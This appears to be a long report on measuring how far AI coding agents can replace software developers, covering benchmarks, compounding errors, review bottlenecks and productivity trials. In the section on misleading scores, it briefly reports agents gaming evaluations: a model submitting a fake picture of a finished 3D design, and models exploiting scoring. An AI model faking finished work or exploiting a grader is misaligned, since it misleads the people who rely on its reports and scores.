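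The kind of work differs too. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that people mostly gave agents repetitive, well-structured tasks, and that narrowly defined tasks generally had higher merge rates than those requiring a broad understanding of the project. Their most favorable result for the agents is that, in matched samples of 2,275 merged pull requests each from agents and people, the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human ones or less often, though most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Those agents ran on models that are now at least a year old, but the result covers only changes that somebody chose to delegate and then accepted.

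### Testing and reviewing code

Researchers can grade the tests that an agent writes by planting small faults in a working program and counting how many make a test fail. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes this measure, called the mutation score, and a system at Meta that uses planted faults to generate new tests. Engineers working on Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests the system produced.

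An agent that tests its own code can also build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. If it counts the 30 days for a refund from the delivery date, when the owner meant the purchase date, its code and tests will agree with each other and both be wrong. Cuadron and Gupta found that the agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, and that those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

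They also tested whether agents could review finished code. Ten models each judged 2,180 pieces of work, half correct and half wrong, with each wrong version paired with a correct one by the same model. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The more lenient ones, including all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong versions. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct versions. A company that replaced its human reviewer with one of these models, set up this way, would gain almost nothing from the review.

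### Release and operation

Once the refund button is live, someone has to notice when refunds stop, work out whether the cause is the app, the payment company or the network, and choose a repair that doesn't make things worse. There is little public evidence about whether agents can do this. APEX-SWE, a benchmark from the AI evaluation company Mercor, includes integration tasks (connecting systems) and observability tasks (diagnosing a system from its logs and measurements). Mercor's *Will AI replace software engineers?* warns against reading the results as the percentage of an engineer's role that a company can remove. It argues that real incidents involve incomplete data and several plausible explanations, and that proposing a fix is different from showing that the service has recovered.

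Mercor has a commercial interest in evaluations, but the distinction is sound and suggests how to build a better test. A company could run a copy of its system with simulated customers, cause a fault without telling the agent, and measure how long the service takes to recover and how many customers lose money before it does. The trial should include days when nothing is wrong, because an agent that tries to fix a healthy payment system can do as much damage as one that misses a fault.

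### Maintenance over many changes

Maintenance has better tests, and most of them are recent. *SWE-CI* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks checked whether code worked but not whether it stayed easy to maintain as the project grew. It tests agents on a continuing series of changes. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own code and measures how wordy and badly structured it becomes at each step. It cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which agents built on their own work over 98 milestones in a handful of projects, and the pass rate fell from 80% to 38%.

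A fall like that is hard to interpret. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out that a later task in a series may fail because it is difficult or because the code it builds on is bad.

Cuadron and Gupta separated the two causes. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each agent had to carry out every request on the code it had left from the previous ones. It started each request in a fresh conversation and never learned whether its earlier work was right. After each request, hidden tests checked the new feature and all the previous ones. On average, the ten agents finished 51% of the chains with every test passing at the end. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 67%. Only 39% of attempts got through all 20 requests without a mistake at any point.

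The researchers then gave agents the same kind of request on top of either human code or agents' code that had passed all its tests. The success rate differed by only about one percentage point on average, so the agents' correct code was nearly as good a base as a developer's. This is indirect evidence about the design stage, which has hardly any tests of its own, because a poor design shows up mainly when somebody tries to change the program. But when an earlier mistake had gone unnoticed, the next request failed about twice as often. Unnoticed mistakes, rather than bad code in general, caused most of the decline.

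Even this benchmark leaves out a good deal of maintenance. Each chain ran offline with fixed library versions, so nothing outside the program changed. That rules out failures like the one in the shop's app, which stopped giving refunds because the payment company changed its message format. The tests also don't measure whether the code is readable or whether the result is what users wanted, and all the projects are in Python.

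### Six stages in a row

Small error rates add up over a whole job. Suppose an agent takes each new feature for the shop through six stages (requirements, design, coding, testing, release and maintenance) and gets each stage right 95% of the time. It would get all six right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). At 99% per stage, that rises to about 94%. If the shop orders 20 features a year, the less reliable agent would make a mistake on about five of them and the more reliable one on about one. To get all six stages right 95% of the time, an agent would need to get each stage right about 99.1% of the time.

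This multiplication assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that a mistake at one doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Without that assumption, 95% success at every stage could mean anywhere from 70% to 95% for the whole chain. It would be 70% if the mistakes at the six stages all fell on different features, since 5% of features would go wrong at each stage, and 95% if they all fell on the same features.

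In practice, mistakes cluster. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, on 16% of the chains, all ten agents succeeded at the first attempt, and on another 16%, none did. If the agents had failed independently, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group. A shop owner should therefore expect a success rate above 74% on ordinary features and a far lower one on a few awkward ones, such as refunds on "three for two" offers.

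Assuming independence also ignores how one mistake leads to others. If the agent misunderstands the refund policy, it may design the records wrongly and write tests for the wrong rule. A failed feature may therefore leave several mistakes to find and repair, some of them in features that depend on it. This doesn't lower the 74%, because that figure already counts a feature as a failure at its first mistake.

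Now suppose someone checks the work once, between coding and testing. By then the agent has got the first three stages right for 86% of features. If the check leads to a repair in 80% of the remaining cases, 97% of features are correct when they reach testing. The agent again gets the last three stages right 86% of the time, so 83% of features are correct at the end.

| Success at each stage | Check | Features right at all six stages |
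|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 74% |
| 95% | One after coding, repairs 40% of faulty features | 78% |
| 95% | One after coding, repairs 80% | 83% |
| 95% | After every stage, repairs 40% | 83% |
| 95% | After every stage, repairs 80% | 94% |
| 99% | None | 94% |

With a check after every stage and an 80% repair rate, an agent that gets 95% of stages right is as reliable as one that gets 99% right without checks. That repair rate is optimistic if the check shows only that something is wrong. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents repaired 8–30% of newly failing tests at the next request when they weren't told about the failure, and 28–60% after a single message that verification had failed. Sending that message after every failed request raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Naming the failing test once helped as much as sending the message about three times without naming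 the test.

A single check at the end, at 80%, would bring the chain's success rate slightly higher, to about 95%, but by then the agent has built later work on the mistake, and customers may have received wrong refunds for months. Who does the checking also matters. The owner can try a few refunds herself after the coding stage. If only a developer can tell that something is wrong, the 94% is the success rate of the agent and the developer together, and the agent hasn't replaced the developer.

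### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to a job because people had either done each project for pay or priced it as paid work. Mazeika and colleagues gathered 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

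In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in those 13 months.

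Part of the rise comes from how people set up the agents. In the July round, a second agent acted as a demanding client, checked the files against the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the other models $50, according to 新智元. A $150 limit isn't far below the median freelancer's price, so an employer would need to know what each success cost as well as how many there were.

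Little of the index is software development. Its 23 categories include video, architecture, product design and music, and only two, web development and game development, consist mainly of writing programs. A few others, such as data extraction, involve some code. Mazeika and colleagues excluded mobile apps, desktop programs and quality testing. They also excluded work that was too hard to judge in their web-based viewer, such as back-end development, which means writing the code that runs on a company's servers. The refund feature depends on back-end code, so the index leaves out projects like it.

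A 41% score is therefore strong evidence that agents can finish a wide range of self-contained computer work, but weak evidence about whether they can maintain a bank's payment system. The judges spent about 11 minutes on each project, long enough to see whether a web game works but not whether anyone could change its code a year later.

### The daily work of a research organisation

Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's work. The models had to gather context and use tools themselves, which many benchmarks don't require. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%.

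In November, Hong (2026) reported on six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. None of the models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

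The average can be 82% even when no task is acceptable because it includes partial credit. If the refund feature meets 82% of its requirements but sometimes pays customers twice, the shop can't use it until someone finishes it. How much work remains depends on which requirements the agent missed, and you can't tell that from the average.

Most of Epoch's tasks are not programming, so the result doesn't apply directly to developers, but a software company could use the same method. It could take the last month of its work, have agents redo it, and have the people who accepted the original work judge the new versions without knowing who made them.

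### The length of tasks that AI can finish

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how far AI has come in software. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and runs an AI model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the time people need rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

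METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time the AI spends on it, so a horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model can work by itself for 12 hours. METR also thinks the times it records for humans are probably longer than an expert would need in her own job, because the people it tests know little about the project when they start.

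OpenAI's o3 model, from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few long tasks to tell the best models apart. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". In an evaluation dated 9 November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

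The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

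*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured in their own use with time horizons that forecasters extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam criticizes the extrapolation, not METR's measurements, but the gap is a good reason not to turn a time horizon into a prediction about somebody's job. A model can fail at work with messy instructions and no automatic check even if it finishes much longer tasks in a tidy test.

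### How a good score can mislead

Before a bug becomes a benchmark task, a person has usually done part of the developer's job. Someone has noticed that refunds are a penny short, decided that this matters more than the other complaints that week, and described it well enough for a stranger to work on. If those steps take a developer an hour and the repair takes another hour, an agent that makes the repair perfectly scores 100% on the benchmark but has done half of the developer's work on that bug.

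Agents can also earn credit without doing the work. In January 2026 METR (2026) changed or removed tasks in its time-horizon test, in some cases because a model could easily exploit the scoring. On one 3D modelling project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of the finished design, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file. Automated judges did badly at such checks. 新智元 reports that they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, although they ranked the models in roughly the right order. Anyone reading a score should find out whether people or programs graded the work, and whether the graders tried to use the result.

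Models may also have seen the answers in training, because their training data includes public projects. Cuadron and Gupta found that three Claude models could reproduce 14–19% of sampled changes from their test projects almost word for word. As far as the data could show, those models did no better on the projects they had memorised, so memorisation probably didn't inflate scores on this benchmark.

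An average success rate gives every task the same weight, but some tasks matter more to an employer than others. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only about 1.2% of their total value, because it succeeded mostly on cheaper ones. The difference can be far larger when failures are expensive. Suppose one agent gets 90 of 100 changes to the shop's app right, and each of its ten mistakes costs £20 to fix. Another gets 99 right, but its one mistake pays every refund twice for a weekend and costs £30,000, which is 150 times the total cost of the first agent's mistakes.

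If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 500 changes, a test of 100 changes has about an 82% chance of missing it. A clean result on 100 changes is compatible with a true rate of disastrous mistakes as high as about 3%. For software that moves money or stores card details, an employer needs many more trials than benchmarks normally run, or a way to undo the damage quickly.

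## Measuring the human work that remains

A company that uses a capable AI agent still pays people to instruct it, check its output and fix its mistakes. The labour that AI saves is the number of hours people would have spent on a piece of software without it, minus the hours they spend with it. Neither benchmark scores nor the share of code that AI writes measures that difference.

### All of the code, part of the work

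Suppose the shop's refund feature takes a small team 40 hours without AI. The developers spend 14 hours writing code and 26 on everything else, from the first talk with the owner to the repairs after release. If an agent writes every line, AI's share of the code is 100%, but the team still has 26 hours of work. AI's share of the code can also understate how much it helped. An agent might search a day's logs and find out in five minutes why some customers got no refund. If a developer then corrects one line by hand, AI has saved her most of a day without writing any of the code.

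The amount of code is no better a measure. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how the eightfold rise in code merged per Anthropic engineer could affect output. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of everything else. Eight times the code, with everything else unchanged, then gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

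It falls further, to about 2, if AI takes almost twice as many lines to do the same thing, as roughly happened when developers used AI in an earlier METR experiment. People also have agents write things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long-running jobs, which adds many lines but little value. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions behind the estimate.

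METR later looked at Anthropic's results instead of its code. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team had high-level access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, within a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. This speedup is much closer to twofold than eightfold, but it isn't a count of hours saved, because the pace of progress also depends on computing power.

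### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Coding takes 14 of the refund feature's 40 hours, or 35%, which is more than most time-use studies find when they count only new code. If coding took no time at all, the feature would still need 26 hours, so the team could finish at most 40 ÷ 26 = 1.54 times as many features, however good its coding agent. In general, if coding takes a share *s* of the job and becomes instant, output per person rises to at most 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its old level. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program can run if only part of it speeds up.

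The other 26 hours of work may grow, because someone has to write instructions for the agent and read code they didn't write. If those hours grow by a fifth, to 31.2, output rises to 40 ÷ 31.2 = 1.28 times its old level, and nearly half of the gain is lost. If they grow by 14 hours, or 54%, the team is back at 40 hours per feature, and an agent that writes all the code has saved no labour.

The table shows how output per person changes when coding becomes instant, for three shares of coding and three changes in the rest of the work.

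| Coding's share of the job | Rest of the work shrinks by a fifth | Rest stays the same | Rest grows by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| 35% | 1.92 | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| 60% | 3.13 | 2.50 | 2.08 |

If a developer spends 15% of her time on new code, an agent that made coding instant would speed up her work by a factor of 1.18. A one-fifth increase in the rest of her work would cancel that gain. An agent that instead cut the rest of her work by a fifth and left coding unchanged would help slightly more, with a speedup of 1.20 (1 ÷ 0.83).

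These sums treat the team's hours as interchangeable, which they often aren't. Say four developers each open five pull requests a week, and the one senior colleague who reviews them can manage 25. Agents double the developers' output to 40 pull requests. Only 25 get through, so the team's output rises by a quarter and the queue grows by 15 every week. The team can train more reviewers, review less carefully, or slow the agents down.

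The ceiling of 1.54 also assumes that every feature still needs the same amount of talking, designing and checking. But people may replace some of that work with code. A developer might build three rough versions of the refund screen in an hour and let the owner pick one, instead of spending an afternoon discussing drawings. Kwa points out that if coding took half the job and the mix of work never changed, total code could at most double, however fast the agent. Anthropic's code rose eightfold, so its staff must have changed the mix. Under Kwa's simplest formula, eight times the code in a job that was 35% coding gives about 2.1 times the output (8^0.35), well above 1.54.

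The disagreement therefore depends on how well extra code can substitute for human work on everything else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one, the case in Kwa's simplest formula, more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of the other, and above one it does so easily. Kwa thinks Anthropic's figures rule out anything below about 0.5. If the elasticity were 0.3, coding would have to be over 100 times faster, and researchers would now be spending only 3.5% of their time on it. But this inference assumes that people write extra code because it is worth their time, and Kwa acknowledges that developers may also write it because agents make it fun.

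### From lines of code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated the elasticity using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most public software projects keep their code. They combined public records with confidential data on Copilot use from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They followed developers from 11 weeks before to 30 weeks after they adopted an autocomplete tool in 2022, or an interactive or autonomous agent in 2025.

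People often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute the extra activity to AI. To avoid this, Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had a similar record, and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because, by 2025, a developer whose work showed no trace of AI might well have been using it privately. They ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, showed a short burst of activity and no clear lasting gain. Among those who took up Docker, a tool for packaging programs, activity settled about 23% above its earlier level. Docker may really make people more productive, but even if the whole 23% were bias, most of the effect of interactive agents would remain.

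The researchers counted output at six levels, each made up of the one below. From bottom to top, they are lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases (the numbered versions that people can download). The table gives the change in each 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
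| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | +30% |

Each of the first three columns shows what that generation of tools added by itself. Adding the commit figures from left to right gives the paper's headline totals of about 40% for someone who uses autocomplete, 140% for someone who also uses interactive agents, and 180% for someone who uses all three. Autonomous agents account for only 34 points of the 180%. The same sum is only about 50% for projects and 30% for releases. There is no release figure for autonomous agents because they couldn't publish a release themselves. Adding the columns is a rough method because the autocomplete users were a different and much more active group than the people who adopted agents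 three years later.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each level needs both the output of the level below and some effort of its own. A pull request needs commits, but also someone to check that they belong together and do what the team wanted. AI can make a person faster at a level, or do the level's work subject to her review. In the second case, unreviewed work does not count as output, so her reviewing time limits how much gets done. The gain from extra code therefore shrinks at each successive level.

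They fitted the model to the autocomplete figures, because autocomplete affects only the writing of lines. The best fit has an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. It also has a weight of 0.75 on the output from below, so a very small increase in that output passes on three quarters of its size. The formula for a large increase is

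(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the factor by which output at the level below has grown. The −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. With autocomplete, lines of code grew to 3.28 times their old amount, and the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files. Feeding 1.54 back in gives 1.30 times as many commits, then 1.19 times as many pull requests, 1.13 times as many projects, and 1.09 times as many releases. The measured figures were 1.51, 1.36, 1.11, 1.14 and 1.10, so the fit is fairly close.

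The formula can also show the effect of an unlimited supply of code. If *A* is infinite, its term disappears and files rise by 59%, but releases, five levels up, rise by only about 9%. This is far below the 54% ceiling in the refund example, which assumes that developers move the 14 hours they save into the other stages so that they can finish more features. Demirer and colleagues instead hold people's effort at each later level fixed, which they describe as a significant simplification. A real team will fall in between, depending on whether its coders can, and do, take up reviewing, design and talking to customers.

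Developers using interactive agents had much larger gains in files, commits and pull requests than the model would predict if those agents, like autocomplete, affected only the writing of lines. For autonomous agents, the model's prediction for commits was about right, but pull requests rose by 72%, twice as much as commits and far more than predicted, because these agents open pull requests themselves. As agents take on later stages, their work has fewer human stages left to pass through, so the gap between code and releases should narrow. The gains also rose with better models. For early adopters of Claude Code, the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

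Some of these percentages are averages of each person's own change, so a beginner counts as much as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but their combined output grows by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, and a company's staff probably resemble the second group more. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because a team that publishes a version every month will publish twelve a year even if each contains twice as many improvements. The researchers had no data on hours worked, so their results show where human work remains but not how long it takes.

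Demirer and colleagues also checked whether the new software reached users. The number of new apps per month on Apple's App Store was between 30,000 and 50,000 from 2023 to early 2025, then rose to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise either. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data leave out software that companies write for their own use.

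### A company told to double its output

Most paid developers work on private code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of them at one company, which sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on how much AI they could use. The study draws on the company's records of AI use and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

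Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The increase took ten months. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. If that share measured the labour saved, each developer would have been producing about ten times as much as before.

AI may not have caused the whole doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer with her own earlier record and with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as she used it more, to about 1.5 times its old level at April 2026 usage. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at once, including those not using the AI tools, so the method can't attribute it. Better models, automated review, or pressure from the target could explain it. He and colleagues therefore estimate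 that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09, although some of their stricter statistical methods give less than 1.5. Developer time per pull request falls by a third if output is 1.5 times as high, and by about half if it is 2.09 times as high.

Gains varied widely around the average. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, though this may be because productive people use more AI. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A bank with 30-year-old software should expect a gain closer to 12%. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7 times.

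Developers given a target like this may be tempted to cheat, for instance by splitting one change into three, but He and colleagues found little sign of it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features per developer more than doubled. Bug fixes rose even more, to 2.6 times their earlier number, but without the company's records of reported bugs, nobody can tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

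The work piled up at review. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mostly by giving review to machines:

| Share of pull requests | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
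| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number she approved without commenting. AI-authored changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than other changes of the same size. For the slowest tenth of changes that received a written comment, the time from first commit to merging rose from 63 hours before the rush to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

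Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, in which case the company saved those hours. Or the company may have postponed the work, since the revert rate doesn't capture slow damage, security holes or code that nobody on the staff understands any more. Postponement is a real possibility, because the AI reviewers that Cuadron and Gupta tested did barely better than guessing, and mistakes that nobody noticed made later work fail about twice as often.

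He and his colleagues consider the company close to an ideal case, so they treat their estimate as an upper limit for other firms at the time.

### Timing people with and without AI

Pull requests are a proxy for work, but a randomised trial can time the work directly. METR ran the best-known such trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers took 246 tasks from the to-do lists of open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

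People still quote this result as if it described current tools, but it predates the agents most developers now use. It still shows that self-reports can be unreliable, since they were off by about 40 percentage points and in the wrong direction.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that its results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", because doing them by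 hand would take 20. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably kept some people away as well.

The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and developers for which AI helps most. METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no change. METR describes the first result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI made developers 6% faster overall, and 12% faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten a lot. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its own estimates.

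In early 2026 METR went back to asking people about their own productivity. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, and asked separately about their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. People spend some of the time they save on things that AI does quickly and that they would otherwise have skipped. Even the value figure may be too high. METR's staff, who know how wrong such estimates have been, gave the lowest ones. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain. METR could look at published work for two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

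METR's newest method gives every participant some AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This measures the gain from moving to a better model, not the total time saved compared with no AI, and it comes from a single pilot task that can be scored by timing the program.

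### Counting a team's remaining hours

An employer can borrow from all of these studies. The first step is to choose a unit of output that a customer would recognise, such as a working refund button or a repaired fault. Pull requests and lines of code are less reliable units because they change in size when AI writes them. Someone who doesn't know which pieces of work involved AI can then sort them into small, medium and large by what the customer gets.

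The team then logs the hours of everyone who works on a sample of these items, including the product manager who answers questions and the senior colleague whom others interrupt. Developers who run several agents at once had trouble telling METR how long a single task had taken, and it is easier to divide up each person's day. A developer who starts three agents and spends a four-hour afternoon switching between them has worked four hours, not twelve, which she can split among the three tasks. If her log for a week adds up to more hours than she worked, it contains a mistake.

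For the 40-hour refund feature, a log might look like this:

| Work on the feature | Hours without agents | Hours with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 10 | 10 |
| Writing code, or instructing the agent | 14 | 3 |
| Testing and review | 8 | 12 |
| Release and routine maintenance | 8 | 8 |
| Extra repairs in the next three months | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 35 |

The agent wrote nearly all the code, and the team saved 12.5% of its hours, so it can finish 1.14 times as many features in the same hours. Without the last row, the saving would look like 17.5%, so the team has to keep the log open for some months after release. It should also check how much of the merged code is still in place by then. He and colleagues cite research by Popescu and others which found that developers change or delete more agent-written code soon after it is merged. Every rewritten line needs another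 round of instructing and reviewing, but a count of merged lines includes the rewrite as additional output. Code that stays in place isn't necessarily good, since developers also leave code alone when they are afraid to change it.

The hardest column to fill in is the one for work done without agents. Old records help if the team kept any, but the work may have changed since. If developers would refuse to give up AI, a company can introduce a new agent to a randomly chosen half of its teams and to the others three months later. It can also follow METR's pilot and randomly assign people to an older or a newer tool. Both methods measure the effect of switching from the current tool, and employers are usually deciding whether to switch. Asking people how much faster they feel is the cheapest method and the worst one, though asking about value works better than asking about speed.

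Some of the hours in the log may achieve nothing. A reviewer who approves 30 changes a week without a comment might be preventing disasters or just adding a delay. To find out, a team can plant known faults, such as a refund that ignores the 30-day limit, in copies of real changes, send the copies through the normal review, and remove any faults that slip through before release. If the reviewers catch most of the faults and the automated review doesn't, the company needs the reviewers' hours. If neither catches many, the company has been paying for a check that doesn't work. For low-stakes changes, the team can run a simpler trial by skipping human review for a random half and comparing the repairs each half needs over the next few months.

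Finally, the log should mark which hours required software skills. Of the 35 hours in the example, the owner could perhaps cover five by explaining her refund policy and trying out the result. The other 30 require someone who can read code, judge a design or find a fault. While any such hours remain, the agent has automated tasks but not the job.

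## Judging whether the remaining human work can be automated too

After an agent has written the code for the shop's refund feature, people still spend 35 hours on the feature, and 30 of those hours need someone with software skills. Some observers expect better models to take over that skilled work as they took over the coding, while others expect people to keep doing most of it however good the models become. Which side is right depends on why a person still does each piece of the work.

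### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that people will keep the remaining work. They divide software development into three layers: deciding what to build, executing the plan (design and coding), and delivering the result, which includes testing, integration and maintenance. In the shop, someone decides what a returned shirt is worth, turns that decision into records and code, and delivers a refund button that still works after the payment company changes its message format. They say AI has compressed the middle layer and left the other two largely unchanged.

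To find out what holds projects up, they looked at what developers write about their own work. Developers have to specify the software, verify it and answer for it, and they have to understand the code and the business well enough to do this. A developer who must answer for a refund system has to learn how it works even if she wrote none of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models won't change this. Deciding requires thinking about users, the market, the company's priorities and sometimes regulation. They expect AI to take over more of these decisions. But once every company can hand a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. They see no end to this because software keeps getting more complex. As for delivery, they consider today's AI too unreliable for a team to ship critical code that nobody has tested and understood.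 Even if it became reliable, societies could choose to keep people answerable through norms, law and policy. They compare the future developer to a crane operator, who supervises and controls the machine that does the heavy lifting.

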